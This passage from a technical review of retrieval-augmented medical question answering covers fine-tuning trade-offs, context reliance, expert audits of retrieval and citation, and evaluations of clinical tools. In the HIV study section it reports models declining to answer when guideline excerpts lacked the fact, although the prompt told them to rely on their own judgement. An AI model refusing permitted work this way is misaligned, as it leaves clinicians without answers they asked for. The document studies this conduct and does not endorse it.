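| BioASQ | short | 76.2 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
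| CovidQA | short or long | 61.4 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| TechQA (IBM support) | long | 59.1 | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| FiQA (finance) | long | 51.0 | 43.4 | 60.6 |
| Lifestyle | long | 61.6 | 49.6 | 66.1 |
| Recreation | long | 58.4 | 49.0 | 61.8 |
| Science | long | 63.6 | 48.4 | 69.3 |
| Technology | long | 63.5 | 49.0 | 70.7 |
| Writing | long | 66.9 | 55.7 | 73.4 |

Tuning on short answers raised scores on all six short-answer tests and lowered them on all seven long-answer tests. The BioASQ score rose 3.8 points, about as much as the scores on film plots (3.0) and PopQA (4.2). The score on the Lifestyle test, with questions such as what a clove of garlic is, fell 12 points. The flat biomedical average combines the gain on BioASQ with a 1.9-point loss on CovidQA, whose answers vary in length. That loss could be chance, since each CovidQA score has a sampling error of about 1.1 points.

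Most of the reference answers in the training data are only a few words long, and the tuned model apparently kept its answers that short even when the question called for a paragraph. On the Lifestyle test, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response fell from 51% to 6%. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports a similar side effect. Fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on questions that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Among responses of similar length before and after tuning, the drop was 22.0%, so shorter answers probably explain only part of the loss.

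ChatQA's losses on multiple-choice exams followed much the same pattern, though a different format caused them. This is domain shift in the broad sense, but not a difficulty with specialist knowledge, and adding medical text to the training data would not obviously fix it.

### Errors that remain with the right passage

Misrahi and colleagues also gave the untuned models oracle passages for two of the tests. The models scored 73% to 83% on Natural Questions and 69% to 79% on BioASQ. Misrahi and colleagues describe this as a gap of 20–30% that remains even with the relevant text, and cite it as a reason to adapt the models.

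On BioASQ, Llama-3-8B scored 78.0% with oracle passages and 77.5% with ordinary retrieval, compared with 82.7% and 69.6% on Natural Questions. Better retrieval would therefore have raised the BioASQ score very little, and most of the remaining errors must come from the reader model, the reference answers or the judge.

One error clearly came from the reader, because the passages contained the answer. The question was whether the protein APOBEC3B is found mainly in the cytoplasm of a cell or in its nucleus. One passage described "the predominantly nuclear A3B" and contrasted it with A3G, which is found only in the cytoplasm. Another placed APOBEC3G in the cytoplasm. The model answered "cytoplasmic", then wrote in support that APOBEC3B is "predominantly nuclear in the cytoplasm of cells". It had apparently confused two proteins whose names differ by one letter and which one of the passages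 abbreviates. The field's vocabulary therefore seems to have contributed to the model's failure to use the evidence.

The judge also made mistakes, such as marking wrong an answer that named the right mutation database and then mentioned another. The 20–30% is therefore an upper limit on the reader's errors. The part specific to biomedicine looks smaller, since each model scored only four to five points lower on BioASQ than on Natural Questions. Even that difference may arise because some BioASQ questions ask for a list.

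### Answers written by a teacher model

If short reference answers cause the harm, training on longer ones should prevent it. Misrahi and colleagues kept the general questions and passages but replaced the reference answers with ones Mistral-7B generated from the same five passages. Training a model to reproduce another model's complete answers is called sequence-level distillation.

Training on the new answers removed the harm. Llama-3-8B beat its untuned version on all seven long-answer tests and on both biomedical ones. Its average over all the tests was 0.66, against 0.61 untuned and 0.58 after training on short answers. It gained 2.8 points on the biomedical tests and 0.9 on the general ones, so D is slightly positive. The 1-billion-parameter model still has a D of −3, but its biomedical score rose from 0.59 to 0.67, twice the gain from training on short answers.

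The scores with oracle passages are the cleanest evidence, because retrieval cannot distort the comparison.

| Reader, with oracle passages | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| tuned on short answers | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| tuned on teacher-written answers | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| tuned on short answers | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| tuned on teacher-written answers | 0.86 | 0.81 |

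With teacher-written answers, general practice helped about as much on biomedical questions as on general ones. The smaller model gained 8 points on biomedical questions and 7 on general ones, and the larger model gained 3 on both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that general training cannot teach a model to use specialist passages. However, the result comes from one biomedical test and one training run per version. A judge that gives full explanations higher scores may also have favoured the distilled models, though presumably in both fields.

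The drop on BioASQ after training on short answers is odd, because Llama-3-8B scored lower with oracle passages (0.75) than with retrieved ones (0.80). The training prompts contained five passages and perhaps the oracle prompts did not, but this is a guess.

Misrahi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the teacher's answers worked. The first is that these answers look like what an instruction-following model would write anyway. Much of the training on two-word answers goes into changing the model's style, while training on the teacher's answers can go mainly into improving how it uses the passages. The results for different kinds of LoRA support this. With short answers, updating only the query and key weights, which determine where the model's attention goes, kept Llama-3-8B's long-form score at 0.58, while updating everything dropped it to 0.49. With the teacher's answers, all the variants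 did about equally well.

The other reason is that the teacher's answers use the passages to explain their conclusions, so the student is trained on examples of how evidence leads to a conclusion. In a check of individual claims, the distilled model's statements did have more support in the passages than the untuned model's. Part of that difference was style, because the untuned model often restated the question, which the checking software counted as an unsupported claim.

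This may also help explain why SimRAG's general first stage raised medical scores by six points while ordinary retrieval tuning did little here. SimRAG's training mix included instruction-following examples and several answer formats.

### Search systems on PubMedQA

Some newer systems learn to search as well as to read. In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided the work among three copies of a base model. One writes search queries, another decides whether the results are sufficient, and the third writes the answer. They trained all three on 8,148 general questions, each requiring facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They then tested the system alongside six others on PubMedQA, with a collection of 270,000 biomedical texts. The table compares the PubMedQA scores with the averages on five general test sets, all in percent.

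| System | Training for search or retrieval | General tests | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIO-8B | general | 42.9 | 76.6 |
| Iter-RetGen | none | 22.8 | 71.6 |
| TRIO-4B | general | 39.9 | 66.6 |
| DRAG | none | 24.9 | 64.4 |
| Self-RAG | general | 15.3 | 62.8 |
| Search-R1 | general | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| IRCoT | none | 15.1 | 45.8 |
| SuRe | none | 17.6 | 25.6 |

Search-R1 is a single model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, search and answer. Iter-RetGen needs no training and alternates between searching and drafting an answer. Search-R1 scores 17.5 points higher than Iter-RetGen on the general tests but 14.8 points lower on PubMedQA. Ren and colleagues conclude that the reasoning-based method does not transfer well to biomedicine.

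The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Ren and colleagues name the base models of the two TRIO versions but not those of the other systems, so Search-R1 and Iter-RetGen may not have started from the same model. Second, the general tests ask for a short phrase, while PubMedQA asks for yes, no or maybe. Search-R1 scores close to the 55.2% that always answering "yes" would get on the standard PubMedQA test set, and SuRe scores below random guessing. These results suggest that the systems had trouble with the answer format.

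Search-R1 also did badly on general questions when retrieval was poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced three of the top five retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, its score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step general questions, fell from 18.4% to 1.4%, while TRIO-8B's fell only from 18.6% to 13.5%. If the biomedical searches returned more useless passages than the Wikipedia searches, Search-R1 would have done badly even if it could read medical abstracts well.

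TRIO-8B is a counterexample to the general claim because it ranked first with only general training. The details of that training may matter. Ren and colleagues trained the answering model in two stages with different rewards. Using a single reward throughout lowered performance by 5.9% on the test sets that matched the training data, but by 17% on two other general sets. They did not test the untrained base model on PubMedQA in the same system, so it is unknown how much the training contributed there. For the same reason, we can't tell whether Search-R1 scored low because its training failed to transfer or because the training did harm.

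### A small model tuned on scientific tasks

A science assistant is an intermediate case because its training is specialist but not medical. Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, using data from OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from the scientific literature. The training tasks include answering from several papers, summarising and editing. Their own collection holds 165,000 open-access papers, mainly in physics and computer science.

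They tested the model on PubMedQA with the right abstract, with passages from their own collection, and with no passages. A physics paper will almost never answer a medical question, so the accuracy with passages from their collection (the middle column of this table) is close to a0, the accuracy without the evidence.

| Model | Right abstract | Physics and computing papers | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
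| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.4 | 49.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fully fine-tuned | 62.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 45.9 | 64.8 |
| LoRA version | 68.0 | 58.0 | 58.1 |

Full fine-tuning left the 3-billion-parameter model no better at using the right abstract, but made it much less vulnerable to useless passages. These had lowered the original model's score by 15.3 points compared with no passages, and lowered it by only 2.6 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also scored 3.8 points lower than the original when it had to rely on memory. A single accuracy score would have mixed these three effects together.

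The paper is inconsistent about which model the LoRA tuning started from, so it is unclear whether tuning helped or hurt. If the base was the 3-billion-parameter model described in the text, tuning raised the score with the right abstract by 5.6 points. If it was Llama 3.1 8B, the base given in a table caption, tuning lowered the score by 7.6 points.

The first column also can't be safely compared with the other two. In that column, where models have the right abstract, accuracy is over 20 points higher than F1 for every model. In the other two, the scores are nearly equal for the tuned models and at most six points apart for the rest. The questions or the permitted answers probably differed, so differences within a column are more reliable.

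### When training favours memory

Under one proposed mechanism, training full of passages could still make a model worse at using them. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked how often models followed a text that contradicted what they knew. This context reliance rose at the start of instruction tuning and then fell. The fall began early, while scores on standard benchmarks were still improving, so those scores alone would not reveal it. The fall appeared with several general tuning sets, including Alpaca and UltraChat, and in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models.

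Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the supplied text agrees with what the model already knows. A simplified calculation shows how these examples can dominate training. Let α be the weight the model gives to the text and 1 − α the weight it gives to its memory, and let s and m be the strength with which the text and memory, respectively, support the right answer. The right answer's score is α·s when the model can answer only from the text, and α·s + (1 − α)·m when it could also answer from memory.

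Under the usual training loss, the upward push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to that answer. With N1 examples of the text-only type and N2 that memory could also answer, the total push on α is

N1·(1 − p1)·s + N2·(1 − p2)·(s − m)

If memory is the stronger source, m is larger than s and the last term is negative. Suppose 100 examples need the text and 900 do not, with s = 1 and m = 1.3. Early in training, p1 might be 0.3 and p2 0.8. The push is then 70 − 54 = +16, and the model learns to rely on the text more. Later, when both probabilities have reached 0.95, the push is 5 − 13.5 = −8.5, and the model learns to rely on the text less. The examples that need the text now contribute little because the model already gets most of them right.

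This could matter for general retrieval tuning, which uses many trivia questions that a large model can answer from memory. A model trained on them might learn to treat the retrieved passages as optional, and then do badly on medical questions it can't answer without them. This possible harm from general training is an inference from experiments on general instruction data, not a result from medical experiments.

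Other evidence suggests that the effect is small with realistic passages. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families. When the contradiction simply substituted one fact for another, the tuned models followed it much less often than the base models. Some of that difference came from answers that gave neither candidate, which is arguably sensible. When the false claim came in a coherent passage with supporting detail, as retrieved passages usually are, both versions followed it between 88% and 100% of the time. Misrahi and colleagues' analysis of individual claims also suggests a small effect. None of the three versions of their smallest model, untuned or tuned, made correct claims that went beyond the retrieved text, although a 1-billion-parameter model has little knowledge to fall back on.

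Different training can also push a model the other way. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds a term to the training loss that rewards attention to statements that contradict the model's knowledge. This term and a step that filters out irrelevant statements together raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 22.5% to 87.7% on a test where the passages contain several deliberately false facts. The test marks an answer as correct when it follows the false facts, so the same model might be dangerous with a collection that contains errors.

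### Attention and the chat format

Instruction tuning may also affect the use of passages through the format of the conversation. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether open models from five families could find a single sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text. They ran the test before and after instruction tuning. Most of the tuned models made more errors than the originals when the prompt used the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Without the template, most of the loss disappeared and some tuned models beat their originals, so the tuned models had evidently kept the ability to find the sentence.

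Wang and colleagues then measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. With the template, the models gave less weight to the user's text and more to their own reply. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers raised the weight on the user's text. Llama-2-13B's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it reached without the template, and its score fell slightly on a test that combines reading with arithmetic. The shift in attention therefore seems to explain only part of the errors.

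They suspect that the habit comes from training conversations in which the user's text isn't needed. To find out how common these are, they scored each reply by the attention it paid to that text:

score = average over the words of the reply of [the largest share of attention that any one attention head gives to the user's text]

At a threshold of 0.6, only 10% to 23% of the examples in three popular tuning sets counted as dependent on the user's text. Wang and colleagues added a special marker to those examples during training and used the same marker in the tests. Scores on SQuAD rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and training set. In some cases, other results got worse. For Llama-2-7B trained on one of the sets, recall of the hidden sentence rose from 34% to 70%, but the model's rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

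This mechanism is probably minor for the reader models in medical comparisons. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the sentence every time in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, which is longer than ten typical passages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to do better on HealthContradict with the chat format than without it, so the direction of the effect depends on the task. The mechanism is also unrelated to specialist text, since a model that attends too little to what the user supplies should have trouble with everyday text too, such as a cookery article.

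### The cost of relying on passages

Training that does increase the use of passages has a drawback. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents. In one version of the training data, all eight were from the question's own field; in another, four were; and in the third, none were. The three versions therefore had similar amounts of text and differed only in its relevance.

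They tested each model on new questions from the same field, with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents. Models trained with more relevant documents were more accurate when the documents supported the right answer, but less accurate when the documents supported a wrong one or when there were none. The pattern held across model sizes and fields, so it isn't limited to health.

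Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let W be the trained weights and τ the task, and let I(W; τ) measure how much the weights reveal about the task. For a context of size k, define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that keeps the expected error at or below ρ

For any larger context size m, I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ), because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and behave exactly like the model with the shorter one, using the same weights. Reaching the same error with the longer context therefore requires no more knowledge in the weights, and perhaps less. This doesn't show that training will find a solution that stores less knowledge.

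The experiments suggest that general training often carries over. When training included relevant documents, the updates shifted from the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, towards the attention layers, which select information from the text. The shift was statistically significant in 19 of 20 comparisons. Uzunoglu and colleagues then restricted training to one kind of layer. Models that updated only their attention layers did better with supporting documents but were more easily misled by conflicting ones, while those that updated only their feed-forward layers did better with no documents. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report a similar trade-off in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. Models trained with supplied text followed it more closely but drew less on their own knowledge.

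This result is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' apparently opposite finding if training strengthens reliance on whichever source makes the answer easier to predict. That source is memory when the model already knows the answer and the text when it doesn't. Experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues on small artificial tasks give some support to this explanation. Reliance on worked examples grew with the number supplied for simple operations on bits and strings, but stayed the same for arithmetic, where more examples did not seem to make the task easier to learn. Kelber and colleagues' model is an exception to the trade-off because it became less vulnerable to useless passages. Irrelevant text is easier to ignore than text that supports a wrong answer, and the training data may have given the model practice in ignoring it.

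The trade-off can also look like domain shift. Suppose that, in every field, general tuning adds 6 points when the evidence is among the passages and subtracts 6 when it is not. With a hit rate of 85% on general questions, the tuned model gains 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 6 = 4.2 points. With a hit rate of 30% in a specialist field, it loses 2.4. The specialist score shows active harm and D is −6.6, even though the model uses specialist passages as well as general ones. To rule this out, a training experiment has to report accuracy with and without the evidence separately, before and after tuning, in both fields. Misrahi and colleagues made this comparison only with oracle passages, and the difference between the fields nearly vanished when the training answers were longer.

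## Expert review of medical systems, from retrieved passage to answer

Comparing a reader's accuracy with and without the evidence is reliable only if the passages containing that evidence are labelled correctly. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical students and doctors provide such labels for 200 medical questions, checking what the retriever found and what the models cited and wrote. The study, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, contains 80,482 judgements and is probably the most detailed record of where a medical RAG system loses information.

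### Facts that an answer must contain

Half of the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were patient cases in the style of the US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once without retrieved passages and once with 16, which gave 800 responses. The biomedical retriever MedCPT retrieved the passages from PubMed abstracts, textbooks, clinical reference articles, guidelines and Wikipedia.

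The experts judged everything against "must-have statements", which are single facts that an adequate answer needs. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, one such statement might be that the rash does not spread from person to person. Physicians had already marked these facts in their own answers to the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split an expert's explanation into single facts and picked out the essential ones. A medical student who sorted 293 of the same facts agreed with GPT-4o 80.9% of the time. The 200 questions have 1,924 must-have statements, an average of nearly ten each.

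Nine medical students compared every statement with all 16 passages for its question and traced each citation to the passage it came from. Nine residents and clinical fellows assessed the responses without knowing which model had written them or whether it had received passages. From these judgements, Kim and colleagues calculated several measures:

- Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, meaning that they support at least one must-have statement, even partly.
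- Coverage is the share of must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supports. It works like a hit rate that counts facts instead of questions.
- Selection precision is the share of cited passages that are relevant, and selection recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited.
- Factuality is the share of the response's own statements that are correct.
- Completeness is the share of must-have statements that the response includes, with half credit for partial statements.

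### Losses in retrieval and citation

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 per question. For 31% of the questions, no passage was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts, so nearly 60% were missing from the text given to the reader model.

Coverage was 53.6% for the patient questions and 27.8% for the exam cases. The length of the patient descriptions and the must-have statements may both contribute to this gap. Exam explanations often discuss why the other options are wrong, and GPT-4o may have kept some of those remarks as must-have statements.

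More of the evidence dropped out when the models chose what to cite. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts covered by the 16 passages | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5 | 27.4 |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Required facts covered by the cited passages | 30.6 | 22.1 |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1 | 34.5 |

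More than half of the passages the models cited were irrelevant. Picking passages at random would still do worse, with a precision of 21.8%. Some of the models' advantage over random picking may come from the models citing passages near the top of the list more often, since relevant passages are more common there.

GPT-4o's recall of 48.5% also understates its performance, because several passages can support the same fact. The passages GPT-4o cited covered three-quarters of the facts that the retriever had found support for, while Llama's covered only a little over half. Llama also supplied many references of its own. Kim and colleagues looked up a subset of such references by hand and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of Llama's, compared with 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

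A citation is only indirect evidence of what a model used. The model may take a fact from a passage without citing it, or cite a passage for a fact it had already learned in training.

### Answers that left out what the model knew

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a difference of 12 responses. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. These changes are fairly small for 200 questions, and the experts agreed only moderately about factuality. Average completeness fell by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama.

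The next table shows where completeness changed. It groups the required facts by what happened to their supporting evidence and compares how fully each model stated them closed-book and with retrieval.

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

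The bottom row is the most informative because Llama evidently left out some facts it could supply without retrieval. Its closed-book answers included 46.7% of the facts that the retriever later failed to support. When it received 16 passages that lacked those facts, it included only 39.4% of them. A multiple-choice score can easily miss this form of misplaced trust, because the model can limit its answer to what the passages discuss without repeating anything false.

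The table also allows a rough version of the fair comparison from the start of this reference, which splits the closed-book score by whether retrieval succeeded. When the rows are weighted by the coverage figures, completeness rose by about 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama when the retriever found support, and fell by 1.7 and 7.3 when it didn't. If those effects stayed the same, coverage would have to reach about 58% for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama to break even. These estimates are approximate because Kim and colleagues averaged coverage over questions but pooled the facts in the table.

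Even for facts that the passages supported, completeness was only about 65% for GPT-4o and 54% for Llama. Some passages gave only partial support, and a model may omit a fact to keep its answer short, but the shortfall is large enough that the models may also have failed to use evidence they were given.

Irrelevant passages led to different kinds of error in two answers. For a question about poison ivy, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer. A better retriever would have prevented this. In the other answer, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body processes the drug. The study used a 400 mg dose but did not examine whether it was safe. This error is closer to the failure that Xu and colleagues describe, because the model had a genuine medical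 paper but drew a conclusion that the paper could not support.

### Citation and cause

Kim and colleagues grouped the facts by what the response with retrieval cited. A model often cites a passage because it has just written down something from it, so the "cited" group will tend to contain facts that the response mentioned. The first two rows of the table therefore may not show that citing evidence makes an answer more complete.

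A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model mentions a certain kind of fact in 60% of its answers, with or without the supporting passage. It cites the passage in 80% of the answers that mention the fact, and in 70% of those that don't, because the passage is also useful for something else. The fact then appears in 63% of the answers that cite the passage and 50% of those that don't. Compared with the overall 60%, citing the passage seems to raise the rate by three points and not citing it seems to lower it by ten, although the passage had no effect.

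The bottom row does not have this problem, because the retriever had already succeeded or failed before the model began to write.

The link between citations and factual errors is just as hard to interpret. Of Llama's statements that cited a relevant passage, 94.0% were correct, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Irrelevant passages may have misled the models, but the retriever may also tend to fail on obscure subjects, which the models know less about anyway. In addition, a passage counted as relevant if it supported any required fact, even if it didn't support the statement that cited it.

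To establish cause, researchers have to change the passages and run the same model again. Kim and colleagues did this by repairing the retrieval system.

### Two repairs

The first repair, rationale-guided query reformulation, changes the search query. The model first answers the question without retrieved passages and explains its reasoning, and the system searches with that response instead of the question. For the young man with painful urination, a good first response would mention chlamydia, which does not appear in the question. The model then answers the original question using the new passages.

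A wrong first answer misdirects the search. In one pediatric case, the model's first answer suggested a parvovirus B19 infection. The retriever then returned passages about that virus but none supporting the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection.

The second repair is a filter that removes irrelevant passages. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to output "yes" or "no", using the experts' relevance labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs. The filter checks the top 256 passages and keeps the highest-ranked ones that it accepts, up to 32 in the main tests. If it rejects them all, the language model answers without retrieved passages.

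In cross-validation, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62. GPT-4o scored 0.44 without training on the task, and accepting every passage would score about 0.36. Training on the expert labels helped, but the filter still makes many mistakes.

### Results on new questions

Kim and colleagues then tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks. The table shows closed-book accuracy in percent, followed by the change in percentage points with ordinary retrieval and with both repairs.

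| Reader | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

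The repairs improved on ordinary retrieval for every model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.5 points higher with the same weights, so poor passages, rather than an inability to read medical text, must have caused at least that much of its error rate. This model gained 4.8 points over closed-book from reformulation alone and 3.9 from the filter alone. For Llama-3.1-70B, reformulation accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

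On 1,278 diagnostic and treatment puzzles from the JAMA medical journals, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%. Retrieval must have made the model get at least 5.9% of its correct closed-book answers wrong. With the repairs, the model reached 84.4%, 1.0 point below its closed-book score. Across the five benchmarks it was also 1.0 point below, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the recovery may have come from giving the model fewer passages that could mislead it, rather than better passages.

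The repairs helped weaker models more on the JAMA cases. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.0 points higher with the repairs than closed-book, while ordinary retrieval lowered its score by 0.3 points. The model also had to list possible diagnoses for 2,019 hospital dermatology consultations, without answer options. Compared with closed-book, its first diagnosis matched the hospital's records 8.2 points more often with ordinary retrieval and 10.5 points more often with the repairs.

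Experts reviewed Llama's answers to a small sample of 27 JAMA cases to see whether the evidence itself had improved. The share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, and coverage rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. But 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant, and the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six. The evidence can therefore remain unreliable even when the score improves. In a separate blinded review of 40 dermatology cases, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases under every condition, including closed-book.

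### A medical model among general ones

MedGemma-27B is a version of Google's Gemma adapted for medicine. If general models fail to use medical passages because they lack medical training, MedGemma should gain more from retrieval than general models with similar closed-book scores.

MedGemma, a medical model, showed no clear advantage in using retrieved passages. With ordinary retrieval, it lost 1.1 points, while gpt-oss-20b lost 0.3 and Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.4. With the repairs, it gained the least of the three. HealthContradict had found that biomedical models were clearly better at using correct documents, but that advantage largely disappeared when other researchers changed the set-up.

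Only one of the three models is medical, and they all differ in size, developer and training. A comparison with the general Gemma model of the same size would be cleaner. Still, the result fits the simpler explanation that the benefit of retrieval depends mostly on how much knowledge a model already contains and how good the passages are.

### When the guidelines lack the answer

An HIV study shows how missing evidence can look like a model's failure to use evidence. For *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 63 open-ended questions, ranging from basic facts to complex patient cases. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B with and without excerpts from HIV treatment guidelines, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5 on comprehension, reasoning and knowledge.

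Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores on all three. But the models often stated that the excerpts did not contain the answer, and sometimes then declined to answer, although the prompt told them to fall back on their own medical judgement. When asked which cells HIV mainly infects, one model discussed the guideline excerpts instead, and GPT-4o marked its answer as a misunderstanding of the question. The needed fact is basic biology, which there is little reason to explain in treatment guidelines.

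The conclusions changed when Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues removed the questions for which the models had reported missing information. Retrieval then improved Llama's answers to both simple and complex patient questions, and lowered its scores only on the basic questions. With retrieval, MedGemma improved on the simpler patient questions but still did worse on the basic questions and the complex cases. MedGemma, the medical model, again made no better use of medical passages than Llama, the general one, though it scored higher without them.

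Removing questions this way can count a model's reading error as a retrieval failure. If a model overlooked the evidence and reported that it was missing, the question dropped out of the analysis. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having people check the passages. The HIV groups are also small, with only ten questions in the one where both models improved.

### When the collection suits the questions

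Retrieval did much better in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on 449 questions that cardiologists use to prepare for their board exam. Each model rewrote the question before searching a collection of 109 cardiology guidelines and consensus documents, plus 14 textbooks.

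All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%, while DeepSeek R1, the best model without retrieval, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%. These general-purpose models therefore benefited from retrieval even in a specialist subject. The retrieval collection was chosen for the exam, which probably helped. The questions are also behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training, and this may have helped too.

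The largest gain, 32.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B (from about 25% to 57.5%), is misleading. The model's closed-book score was low partly because it chose option A too often, which it stopped doing with retrieval. The two conditions also used different prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from the instructions rather than the retrieved cardiology text.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a reader model gains when it has the evidence. Its dermatology system, CORA, checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient and searches again if they aren't. The paper compares scores only on the questions for which CORA rated the evidence sufficient, fewer than half of the total. The table shows the change in accuracy from closed-book answering, in percentage points.

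| Reader | Established exam questions | Questions from new case reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.3 | +3.4 |
| Llama 4 | +1.4 | +10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +1.8 | +9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +3.9 | +18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | +8.6 | +22.7 |

All five general-purpose models improved, though GPT-5's gain on the exam questions could be due to chance. The new case reports appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. That may explain the larger gains on the case-report questions, but those questions also had no answer options, which left the models with more errors to correct. CORA itself decided when the evidence was sufficient, so we can learn little from the results about the other half of the questions, where retrieval could have done harm.

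### Tools that clinicians already use

OpenEvidence is a commercial retrieval tool that answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. Evaluations in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether it is better than a general model.

A study from NYU Langone in *Nature Medicine* found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI. The study used 500 benchmark questions, which the general models may have seen in training, and 100 real clinical questions that 12 physicians helped to grade. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, while the researchers stood by their results and disclosures.

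Two weeks later, a larger study favoured OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The physicians did not know which system had written which answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

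OpenEvidence conducted the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may choose the tool for the kinds of question it answers well. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality, but the physicians in that analysis saw the answers without citations.

Neither result isolates the effect of domain shift. Feng and colleagues turned on web search for the general models, so every system could retrieve. The systems differed in their collections, prompts, answer styles and underlying models, and any of these could explain the preference. On the cardiology questions, OpenEvidence scored 81.3%, almost the same as GPT-4o's closed-book score of 80.9%.

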